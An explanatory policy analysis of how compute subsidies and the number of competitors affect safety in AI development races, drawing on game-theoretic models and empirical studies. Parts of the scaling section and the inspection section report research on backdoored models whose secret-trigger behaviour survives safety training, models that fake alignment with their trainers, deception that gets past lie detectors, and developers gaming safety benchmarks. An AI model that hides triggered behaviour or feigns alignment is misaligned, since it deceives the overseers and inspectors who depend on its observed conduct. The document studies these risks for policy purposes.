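The contest is the raffle again, with performance in place of tickets. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. When any developer can cause the disaster, and σ is the chance that none does, a developer expects a payoff of

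σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ).

The model includes two ways of calculating σ. In the first, each developer may cause a disaster independently, so two developers who are each 80 percent safe have a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of both avoiding one. In the second, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one stays at 80 percent whichever developer wins. The first version seems closer to a race in which a laggard's model could also do great harm, while the second suits a race in which only the strongest system is dangerous.

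These equations have no neat general solution, so a computer solves them numerically. It starts from a guess about each developer's spending, then repeatedly calculates each one's best response to the others until the spending levels form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no developer would gain by changing only its own.

### When a lower price helps

For two identical developers, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. A subsidy lowers the price, so it has the opposite effect in each case.

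To see why, suppose a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c. This multiplies its odds of safety by c^(α − θβ). If α and β are 0.5, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). With θ = 1.5, the odds fall by 16 percent, because the stronger model is harder to make safe and the extra safety compute doesn't make up for it. With θ = 0.5, they rise by 19 percent.

The table shows what this means for two developers who each start with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

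| θ | Joint chance of no disaster at first | Both kinds of compute doubled | Price halved and developers choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 68% | 67% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 59% | 62% |

The third column shows only how safety scales when developers double everything, which is not their equilibrium response to a new price. The last column solves the equations for developers who lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0), a case that *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* does not work through. With θ = 1.5, each developer slightly more than doubles its safety compute but raises its performance compute by only 78 percent. As disaster becomes more likely, extra safety protects more of the expected prize, so the developers become a little more careful. With θ = 0.5, they become a little less careful. In both cases, they offset only part of the effect of cheaper compute.

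In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the paper, Jensen describes the result as a new way of putting the familiar argument for slowing down AI. If safety takes a growing share of compute as models improve, expensive compute is good for safety and a general subsidy is bad for it.

### When only one developer gets the subsidy

Governments and cloud companies rarely give every developer the same discount, so a subsidy usually changes the gap between rivals as well as how much compute they can afford.

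A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, provided that developers lose more than the prize in a disaster. Once its rivals can no longer compete, the subsidised developer doesn't need to hurry and can use its cheap compute for safety. If θ is positive, the rivals also become less dangerous, because they have little reason to push performance and weaker models are easier to keep safe.

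This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. As Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, a developer that values performance apart from winning the race, for example because a better model earns more even without a competitor, will keep spending on performance after the race is over. Frontier developers do earn more from better models, so the result only weakly supports backing a national champion.

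A moderate subsidy, too small to end the race, can do harm. Unless θ is fairly low, safety falls at first as one developer's compute gets cheaper, and recovers only when the price is very low. A developer with a small lead still has to defend it, and a rival slightly behind may cut corners on safety to catch up. Even a half-price discount is moderate by the paper's standard, and no existing public programme is nearly large enough to end a race.

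If the subsidy can't be that large, it matters whether it goes to the leader or the laggard. Jensen and colleagues consider a developer that gets twice as much performance from the same compute as its rival. When θ is moderately high, a half-price subsidy to the leader is best, since it relieves the pressure on the developer most likely to win. When θ is higher still, giving no subsidy is safest. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety while they are evenly matched, and helping the leader may push the laggard to take risks. In that case, if each developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the laggard.

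Subsidising the more cautious developer can reduce safety. The paper first treats caution as a belief about how hard safety is. Both developers have the same true A, which is 10 in the example, but one thinks its A is higher and so spends too little on safety. Subsidising the cautious developer is better if the careless one is extremely overconfident and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the careless one is only somewhat overconfident, subsidising it may be better.

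This happens because the two developers respond differently to falling behind. When the cautious developer gets the discount, its careless rival cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for the added danger. When the careless developer gets the discount, it feels less pressure to hurry, and its cautious rival won't sacrifice much safety to compete. The same can happen when caution means expecting a disaster to be more harmful. In one of the paper's examples, where one developer considers a disaster twice as harmful as the other does, subsidizing the less worried developer is better at every value of θ. In another, where safety work is ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidizing the more worried developer is better when θ is high.

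This is a problem for anyone who wants to give cheap compute to the laboratory with the best reputation for safety. A developer that cares only about safety would be an exception, but such a developer is unlikely to be in the race.

### How far to trust these results

The paper calls its findings claims because they haven't been proved mathematically. Each claim was tested by solving the model on a computer at a finite set of parameter values, concentrated among those the paper considers most likely, and was accepted if it held at all of them. An exception could therefore lie between the tested values.

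The model also has a single period, so developers choose once, knowing one another's abilities and beliefs, and cannot react when a rival releases a surprisingly strong model or has an accident. They cannot enter or leave the race either, so a subsidy that adds a competitor needs a different analysis. According to the paper, the model is probably a poor reflection of situations where a developer might prefer to quit. Suggested extensions in the paper include entry and repeated decisions.

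In the model, developers can always buy more compute at the going price. If the supply of chips is fixed, subsidizing every developer adds no compute, so it doesn't change their safety, whatever the value of θ. So the first result applies to subsidies that last long enough for suppliers to expand production.

### Does safety get harder as models grow?

Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, but the condition θ > α/β can be rewritten in terms of a quantity that experiments can estimate. To keep the odds of safety constant, a developer has to increase its safety compute in proportion to Xₚ^k, where k = θβ/α, so the condition is the same as k > 1. Cheaper compute is therefore bad for safety if safety compute has to grow faster than performance compute, and good for safety if it can grow more slowly.

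*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale 2026) estimates exponents of this kind. Canale argues that safety isn't a single property, so he takes one problem at a time and asks how much compute it takes to bring models of different sizes to the same standard. He published two sets of measurements in October 2026, having registered his methods before he saw the results.

| Problem | Models | Exponent | Canale's reading |
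|---|---|---|---|
| Text added to fool a spam filter | Pythia, 8 sizes | 0.60 | Scale helps |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 7 sizes | −0.05 | Scale helps |
| Risky statements about what the model would do | Qwen2.5, 7 sizes | 0.48 | Scale helps |
| Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong | Qwen2.5, 7 sizes | 0.83 to 0.89 | Undetermined |
| Hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off | Qwen2.5, 5 sizes | None | Depends on whether the trainer knows the trigger |

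The first row comes from existing data on Pythia, a family of small open models all trained on the same amount of text. The compute used to train each model is therefore proportional to its size, so the exponent can stand in for k. The compute needed to resist the attack fell from about 0.3 percent of the original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. The exponent matches k less closely for the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, because models of different sizes also differ in design and training.

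None of the estimates is above 1, which would favour cheaper compute. But the largest model had 72 billion parameters, and Canale makes no claim about frontier systems. For false answers and risky statements, the exponent also rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale measured the cost of applying a known remedy, but developers must also pay to discover remedies for new problems. AI systems able to do safety research might eventually change the cost of discovery.

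An average exponent across several problems would be misleading, because the fastest-growing problem eventually dominates. Suppose one problem accounts for 99 percent of the safety bill and has an exponent of 0.5, while another accounts for 1 percent and has an exponent of 1.2. After a thousandfold increase in scale, the second makes up 56 percent of the bill, yet it would barely have affected a fit to small models.

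Attackers also benefit from cheap compute, but the Jensen model doesn't include them. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models to resist inputs designed to fool them, then attacked the models again. Canale reused their Pythia data. Larger models learned to resist from fewer examples but needed more compute. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacks succeeded more often at every size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so it might disappear at some larger size, but that is a long extrapolation because most of the tests used simple tasks such as sorting email.

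Studies of finished models show how larger models behave, but not how much safety work went into them. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models that plan a robot's actions. In one task, the robot must put down a knife with a child nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal, but shutting it in a drawer is the safe choice. Among 18 open models, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of tasks with a workable plan by 26.8 percentage points, but the share with a workable and safe plan by only 12. The share with a workable but dangerous plan therefore rose by almost 15 points.

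Larger models in that study mostly completed more tasks of both kinds. Their tendency to avoid danger, whether or not the plan worked, ranged only from 38 to 57 percent, although the largest model had over 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. Three commercial models from OpenAI and Google that reason at length before answering did much better, at 71 to 81 percent. Other commercial models did not, and neither did open models that reason, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

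In other studies, the effect of model size varies. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares sycophancy in two generations of Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored worse than the smaller Flash model (1.94 against 1.71, where lower is better), but in generation 3.0 Pro scored slightly better (1.46 against 1.53). *SafeRBench* (2025) finds that reasoning models become safer with size up to a point, after which they can become overly helpful and treat harmful requests as legitimate. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), larger models made less erratic mistakes than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more erratic mistakes on the hardest ones.

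A developer's practices seem to affect safety more than the size of its models does. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares models from the same organisation and finds almost no consistent link between capability and safety. The average correlation was −0.14 on a test of misaligned behaviour and +0.26 on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules. Models of similar capability from different organisations differed considerably in safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety training reduced vulnerabilities much more than general improvement would have.

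If so, θ can change. Better methods or customers who insist on safety could lower it. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, expects governments and large companies to be more demanding than consumers, who often can't tell how safe a product is. It also warns that when developers use models internally, outsiders may learn less about them and governments may struggle to manage the risks. These internal models may well matter most in a race to automate AI research.

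The evidence that cheaper compute helps safety is weakest on the problems most closely connected with catastrophe. Canale's review of earlier work includes findings that hidden behaviours survive safety training best in the largest models, and that some models pretend to share their trainers' aims only once they are large enough. It also includes one encouraging result, from Meta's Llama models. When a lie detector was very reliable, deception that got past it fell from 34 percent for the smallest model to 14 percent for the largest. The case that cheaper compute helps safety is reasonable for everyday faults, but studies of deception disagree about whether larger models are safer or more dangerous.

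### Paying developers to be careful

A subsidy could avoid some of this uncertainty by rewarding what a developer does. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies such rewards, along with penalties, in a race between two teams. In each round, a team either takes precautions, which costs money and slows it down, or skips them. The first team to finish wins a large prize, but if it skipped the precautions, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

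Suppose careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two careless teams then reach the prize sooner than two careful ones, which is worth the danger if the chance of disaster is below one third. If the chance is above 78 percent, careless teams do so badly that teams abandon carelessness on their own. Teams face a dilemma between these limits. Both would do better if both were careful, but a careless team always beats a careful one to the prize, and teams tend to copy whoever is more successful.

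In this model, the teams themselves reward and penalise each other. A careful team can slow down a careless rival, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another careful team by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the team that takes it. In the dilemma, penalties usually work better, and they can help even when they slow the careful team as much as the careless one. Rewards work better only when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient far more. When the chance of disaster is low, penalties discourage fast work that would have left both teams better off. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how great the danger is, and penalties when it is known to be high.

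Their advice applies only partly to frontier AI. In their model, only the careless team suffers from a disaster, whereas a shared hazard would also hurt its rivals and the public. Counting that harm would shrink the range of conditions in which carelessness is acceptable and weaken the case for preferring rewards. Rewards also speed up careful teams, which is a benefit in their model but not if faster progress is itself dangerous.

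A compute discount for careful developers would work like one of these rewards, except that an outsider would pay for it. The discount might have to be large. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a careful developer needs 2.25 times as much compute to match a rival that moves 1.5 times as fast. To buy that much for the same money, it would need a 56 percent discount.

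*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* ends by suggesting that providers could sell compute more cheaply to developers who commit to a level of safety. In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen summarises a follow-up paper with Trager and Emery-Xu that compares three policies a third party could use. It can subsidise only safety research, subsidise all the spending of developers whose plans meet a safety standard, or fine developers who fail to meet the standard. All three do more for safety than an unconditional discount. The subsidy tied to a standard and the fine can achieve considerably more than the subsidy for safety research, at a lower cost.

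Giving the discount for meeting a safety standard is different from giving it to a developer that already looks safe. Suppose a developer plans to buy 100 units of compute and an auditor approves its plans. A 20 percent discount then lets it buy 125 units for the same money. If all the extra compute goes into performance and θ is positive, the developer may no longer meet the standard it has just passed. The auditor therefore has to judge the plan the developer will follow once it has the subsidy. Tying the discount to the standard also avoids favouring the cautious developer, since any rival can earn the same discount by meeting the same standard.

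Developers might even welcome the fines. Each might prefer a careful race but fear that the others will cheat, and a fine large enough to stop the others removes that fear.

A discount for meeting a safety standard has to be worth more to the developer than what it gives up to meet the standard. If meeting a standard took 1 percent of Anthropic's compute at its 2026 rate of spending, it would cost about $250 million a year, two and a half times National Compute's entire planned gift to the Genesis Mission. Private suppliers could offer discounts of that size, but a cloud company that wants to sell more chips has little reason to turn away a customer who fails a safety test.

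Customers' demands give developers some incentive to invest in safety even without a discount. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that owns an AI model and several firms that build products on it. An accident, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, hurts the firm that built the product, so firms are willing to pay for a safer model. But the firms keep part of the gain from the owner's safety work, so the owner may invest too little. A required minimum level of safety raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and may drive the owner out of the market. A discount for meeting the minimum could keep the owner in. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. He also assumes that extra safety work never makes a model less useful, so his model lacks the trade-off between safety and usefulness that is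 central to the Jensen model.

### What an inspector would have to check

Enforcement is imperfect, and its difficulty depends on what the subsidy is meant to achieve. Conditions on how the subsidised machines are used are the easiest to check. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lends researchers a computing cluster only for safety projects it has approved in advance, according to its *New Project Approval Form*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends that governments explore conditions on access to public compute. But a funder that approves a project learns little about the recipient's other work. A frontier developer buys chips from several suppliers, and an inspector would need records from all of them to know how many it has bought.

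Checking how a developer divides its compute is harder, since someone must decide what counts as safety research. The legal scholars Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel want to use the tax system to encourage more of it (TaxProf Blog, *Eyal & Arbel*, 2025), but they also complain that some existing efforts are safety-washing, done mostly for show. A tax break or discount for safety spending would give companies one more reason to label work they meant to do anyway as safety research.

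The policies that do best in the follow-up paper require an inspector to judge safety itself, but there is no agreed standard for doing so. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* compares the situation with road safety before the modern seat belt, and argues that positive incentives are useful partly because they would help develop the tests and standards that later laws need. That is a good reason to fund research on testing, but a large discount tied to today's tests would reward developers for passing tests of uncertain value.

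Those tests often disagree. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that a model's score on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks, predicted its resistance to jailbreaks well, with a correlation of 0.72 after controlling for general knowledge. Two other safety benchmarks, R-Judge and InjecAgent, predicted it poorly. A developer could choose the test on which its model scores best, or train its model on whichever test the subsidy requires.

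The planted behaviours in Canale's experiment show how a model could pass an inspection honestly and still be unsafe. When the trainer knew the secret trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour. When the trainer didn't know it, ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five model sizes. An inspector who also didn't know the trigger would probably have seen a well-behaved model.

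*Both eyes open* (2023) considers private regulators whom the government pays to oversee AI companies. If they keep the payment whatever happens, they can save money by doing poor work. The paper proposes taking the payment back from a regulator that fails to detect an unsafe company, which requires a separate institution to watch the companies. The same rule could apply to a developer's compute discount. It works for faults discovered while the developer can still repay, so it would do more to prevent ordinary accidents than a catastrophe.

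## What happens to safety when a subsidy adds a competitor?

In the Jensen model, the same developers stay in the race whatever the price of compute. An entry subsidy can add a developer, which may change how careful the others are even if they pay the same for their chips as before. Most theorists who have modelled this find that having more developers makes the race more dangerous, but one finds that it can make the race safer.

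### Why an extra team can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a simple model that much of the later work on AI races cites, usually from the paper's 2016 journal version. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

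Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing to a rival. The cost is an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

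se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 75 percent with four. The risk rises because a team's carelessness costs it something only when it wins, and that happens less often in a larger field.

The results change when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and can be careful if it is strong. When everyone's capability is public, the best team always wins, and it needs only enough speed to keep the second-best team from trying to overtake it. Its safety is then its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for teams with an enmity of 0.5, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

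| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams make a disaster less likely in only one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five. The table also shows that the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions an exception: a team that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

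Frontier developers can test one another's released models, so the last row probably describes them best, although they also keep some models private. In that case, the leader's safety depends only on its gap over the second team, so subsidising a newcomer that ranks fifth doesn't change it. But if the leader is 0.4 ahead and a subsidy helps the second team halve that gap, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when e = 0.5. The public programmes in India and Switzerland have so far supported developers well behind the leaders, which does no harm in this model.

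The model does not include compute, so it cannot show how large a subsidy would need to be to close the gap. It also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed brings AGI sooner and raises the firm's chance of being first, but leaves less for safety.

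When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, firms would race in those conditions because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Suppose winning without a catastrophe is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −150 to it whoever wins, and any winner has an even chance of causing one. Winning is then worth −25 on average. If a rival wins, the firm faces the same chance of catastrophe with no hope of the prize, which is worth −75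 on average. The firm would therefore rather win than lose, although it would be better off if nobody built AGI.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* examines a similar puzzle between countries, namely why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could fail catastrophically. It models their race as one in which each side wants to move first.

The critical number also matters for subsidies that add no firms. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it has opposite effects on the risk of catastrophe above and below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on both safety and capability. Above the critical number, the same support would presumably raise the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests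 limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. It is unclear whether the number of frontier developers today is above or below the critical number.

A government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed could make this race safer by encouraging private developers to be more cautious too. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach. But private developers probably won't respond to a public project unless it is a serious contender, and Apertus, the Swiss public model, is well behind the frontier.

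### When more rivals mean more restraint

A year earlier, one of the same researchers, writing alone, had instead found that two rivals can be the worst case and that additional ones reduce recklessness (Polborn, 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*).

In his model, each rival decides how loosely to restrict its version of the same technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but beyond some unknown point the technology destroys everyone. That risk depends only on the loosest setting any rival chooses. A rival with tighter restrictions loses ground without making anybody safer, so all of them end up at the same setting.

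They can hold that setting only if nobody gains by loosening it further. Let v be the value of winning, measured as a multiple of the harm from a catastrophe, and let α measure how strongly the contest rewards a stronger technology. Polborn's condition is that loosening the setting by 1 percent must lower the chance of survival by at least

α(N − 1)v / [N(N + v)] percent,

where N is the number of rivals. A lower figure generally allows them to settle on something safer. If α is 1 and winning is worth half as much as a catastrophe costs, the figure is 0.100 with two rivals, 0.095 with three and 0.073 with five. In a larger field, a little extra strength is less likely to change who wins, while being wiped out is as bad as ever.

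The result depends on v, which measures how much the rivals want to win. If v is 10, the figure rises from 0.42 with two rivals to 0.51 with three and 0.54 with four. The formula implies that a third rival reduces recklessness only when v is below 1. Someone considering human extinction will probably put v far below 1. A company that weighs its profits only against its own bankruptcy might not, because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

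The newcomer's v also matters, because only the rival with the highest v determines which settings can last. If a fourth rival with v = 1 joins three with v = 0.5, the figure rises from 0.095 to 0.15, whereas a fourth rival with v = 0.5 would have lowered it. A programme that subsidises many entrants is more likely to include a reckless one.

The rivals in Polborn's model also have to coordinate, because everyone abandoning all restrictions is always another equilibrium. He relies on an argument that rivals will naturally settle on the best equilibrium available. Newcomers add no danger of their own in the model because all the rivals share one unknown threshold. If developers can fail in different ways, each newcomer adds another chance of failure.

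### Two, three or four laboratories

Gan puts numbers on the effect of an extra laboratory. His model covers a period of rapid progress, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A laboratory that slows down gives safety research more time, and he calls the resulting reduction in danger the value of a month. A value of 1 percent means that one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if this value reaches a hurdle of

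Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake.

The hurdle has three parts. The first is the discount rate r, which reflects how much less a reward is worth when it is delayed. The second, (N − 1)r, arises because each laboratory counts only 1/N of the hazard its speed creates. The third, κ(N − 1)π, comes from the chance to take the prize from rivals. If one rule set the same research share for every laboratory, only r would remain, since no laboratory could get ahead.

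| Laboratories | Waiting | Uncounted hazard | Contest | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.75% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The row for three laboratories is mostly an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He fits κ to his assumption that the three laboratories spend half of their compute on research. The other rows show what his equations imply if that scenario is right. With four laboratories, the share of compute spent on research stops at 95 percent only because he reserves 5 percent for safety, so adding a fifth laboratory changes nothing.

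The results are sensitive to κ. At the fitted value, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If κ were half as large, three laboratories would devote only 8 percent of their compute to research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent, lower than the table's figure for two laboratories. Uncertainty about the advantage of being first therefore matters at least as much here as whether there are two or three competitors.

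The table also assumes that the total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many laboratories there are. This isolates the effect on incentives, but means a new laboratory adds no danger of its own. In a variant, Gan gives every laboratory the same hazard as one of the original three. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent with two laboratories, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so a fourth laboratory would make the others slightly less hurried.

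But a fourth laboratory would also be another place where a catastrophe could begin. If all four still spent half of their compute on research, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 84 percent. Their slightly slower pace offsets part of this increase, but Gan finds that total risk still rises as laboratories join, in every case he calculates, up to five laboratories.

Both versions assume that the newcomer is as good as the established laboratories. Suppose instead that it is expected to finish two years after three equally matched leaders. Under Gan's formula, it would have about a 5 percent chance of winning the prize, so the leaders would have little reason to speed up in response. This case better describes the newcomers that public programmes support today. A newcomer backed by a cloud company could come much closer to the leaders, as Anthropic did.

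### New compute or a smaller share for everyone

A subsidy may pay for chips that suppliers would not otherwise have made, or it may give a newcomer chips that other developers would have used. Gan's model fits the first case, because each new laboratory arrives with its own full stock of compute, so adding a fourth laboratory increases the total by a third. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model fits the second, because they divide a fixed pool of compute among more developers. Their assumption suits the next year or so, and Gan's suits a period long enough for the supply of chips to grow. If a subsidy gives existing developers more compute without adding a rival, the Jensen model and the result about resources per firm are better guides.

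Gan's assumptions suggest that a fixed supply of chips would cancel only part of the danger from a fourth competitor. Dividing the same compute among more developers slows each of them down. If four laboratories shared the compute of three and still spent half of it on research, Gan's equations imply that they would finish in 19.7 months instead of 18. But four laboratories face a higher hurdle than three, so they would spend 95 percent of their compute on research and finish in about 16 months, with roughly a 79 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan doesn't work through this case, but it follows from his assumptions.

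The raffle model's result was more reassuring. When ten rivals shared the compute of five, each had half as much and could not train such large models. Laboratories in Gan's model avoid this limit by taking compute away from customers, since they have no income from customers to lose. Real developers need that income to pay for their chips and could not divert nearly as much compute, so the true effect of dividing compute probably lies between the two models' results.

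### What people do when they fall behind

All of these models assume that developers calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple two-player race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more right away. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

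The player in front then won a prize but might lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The player behind won no prize and faced no risk of a setback.

The experiment did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Players whose risk could reach 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those whose risk could reach only 60 percent, and a test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In the researchers' fullest statistical model, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

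The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so each step behind raised them by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model left out players' first moves. After players had themselves chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that they took slightly more risk when they were ahead.

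Even if the effect is real, it gives no clear reason to subsidise laggards. Suppose a subsidy closes a one-step gap. The laggard becomes less likely to take risks, but the leader loses its lead and becomes more likely to take them, by about the same amount. Imitation could matter more. If a subsidy makes the more reckless developer more cautious, its rival may become more cautious too, but a reckless newcomer could encourage others to take risks.

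The game also encourages recklessness in whoever is behind, because only the player in front can suffer a setback. If all players shared the hazard, the one behind would have more to fear from its own carelessness and from everyone else's. Every race had two players, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of adding a third.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models as players and extended it to up to five players. They tested seven versions of commercial and other models, each as served by its provider. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could also respond differently to a rival's last move or to being behind.

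These results are a poor substitute for evidence about companies. Some models could state the rules but lost track of who was ahead or miscalculated their expected payoff, and rewording the same game could change their choices. The larger games also differed in their payoffs, not just in the number of rivals. When everyone chose Safe, each player gained 0.33 per round in a three-player game but lost 0.2 in a five-player game, because more players shared the same benefit. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and do not claim to have measured the effect of an added competitor.

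### Could rivals hold back together?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Some critics reply that this is the wrong game if a catastrophe is likely enough. Suppose winning without a catastrophe is worth 1 to a developer, a catastrophe costs it 9, and nothing changes if everyone pauses. A developer that races alone then gains on average only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent. Above that, it would rather pause if its rival also pauses.

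If the rival races, though, the developer should race too, since pausing would not remove the danger. The game then has two stable outcomes, in which both race or both pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. An agreement to pause needs trust and a way to check on rivals, but nobody has an incentive to break it while the others comply.

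An extra competitor does not change the 10 percent threshold, but it makes it harder for a developer to trust that all its rivals will pause. If each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of pausing, the chance that at least one races is 10 percent with one rival and 34 percent with four. As in Polborn's model, which developer enters can matter more than how many enter. A newcomer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, below the threshold, will race even if everyone else pauses.

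In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to cut safety to very low levels as they race. According to an AI-generated abstract, he thinks they have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or enforcing an agreement on one part of the problem, like publishing safety research. Suppose two careless racers each have an even chance of winning, and the winner has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each then has a 20 percent chance of winning safely. If a coin toss removes one of them and the other can work slowly enough to cut the risk to 10 percent, each has a 45 percent chance of winning safely before the toss, so both gain as long as the loser stops. A subsidy that let a newcomer enter after the toss would restart the race.

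*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government or a binding contract. Each firm can change its speed at any moment and sees what the other does. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Pacing means that evenly matched firms keep level with safety knowledge once they reach it.

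Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year, and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed. Pacing then gives growth of 10 percent a year without the danger. It is worth at least as much to the firms as racing forever if racing carries a steady hazard of 10 percent a year or more. In general, the hazard has to be at least

(1 − g)(α − β),

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

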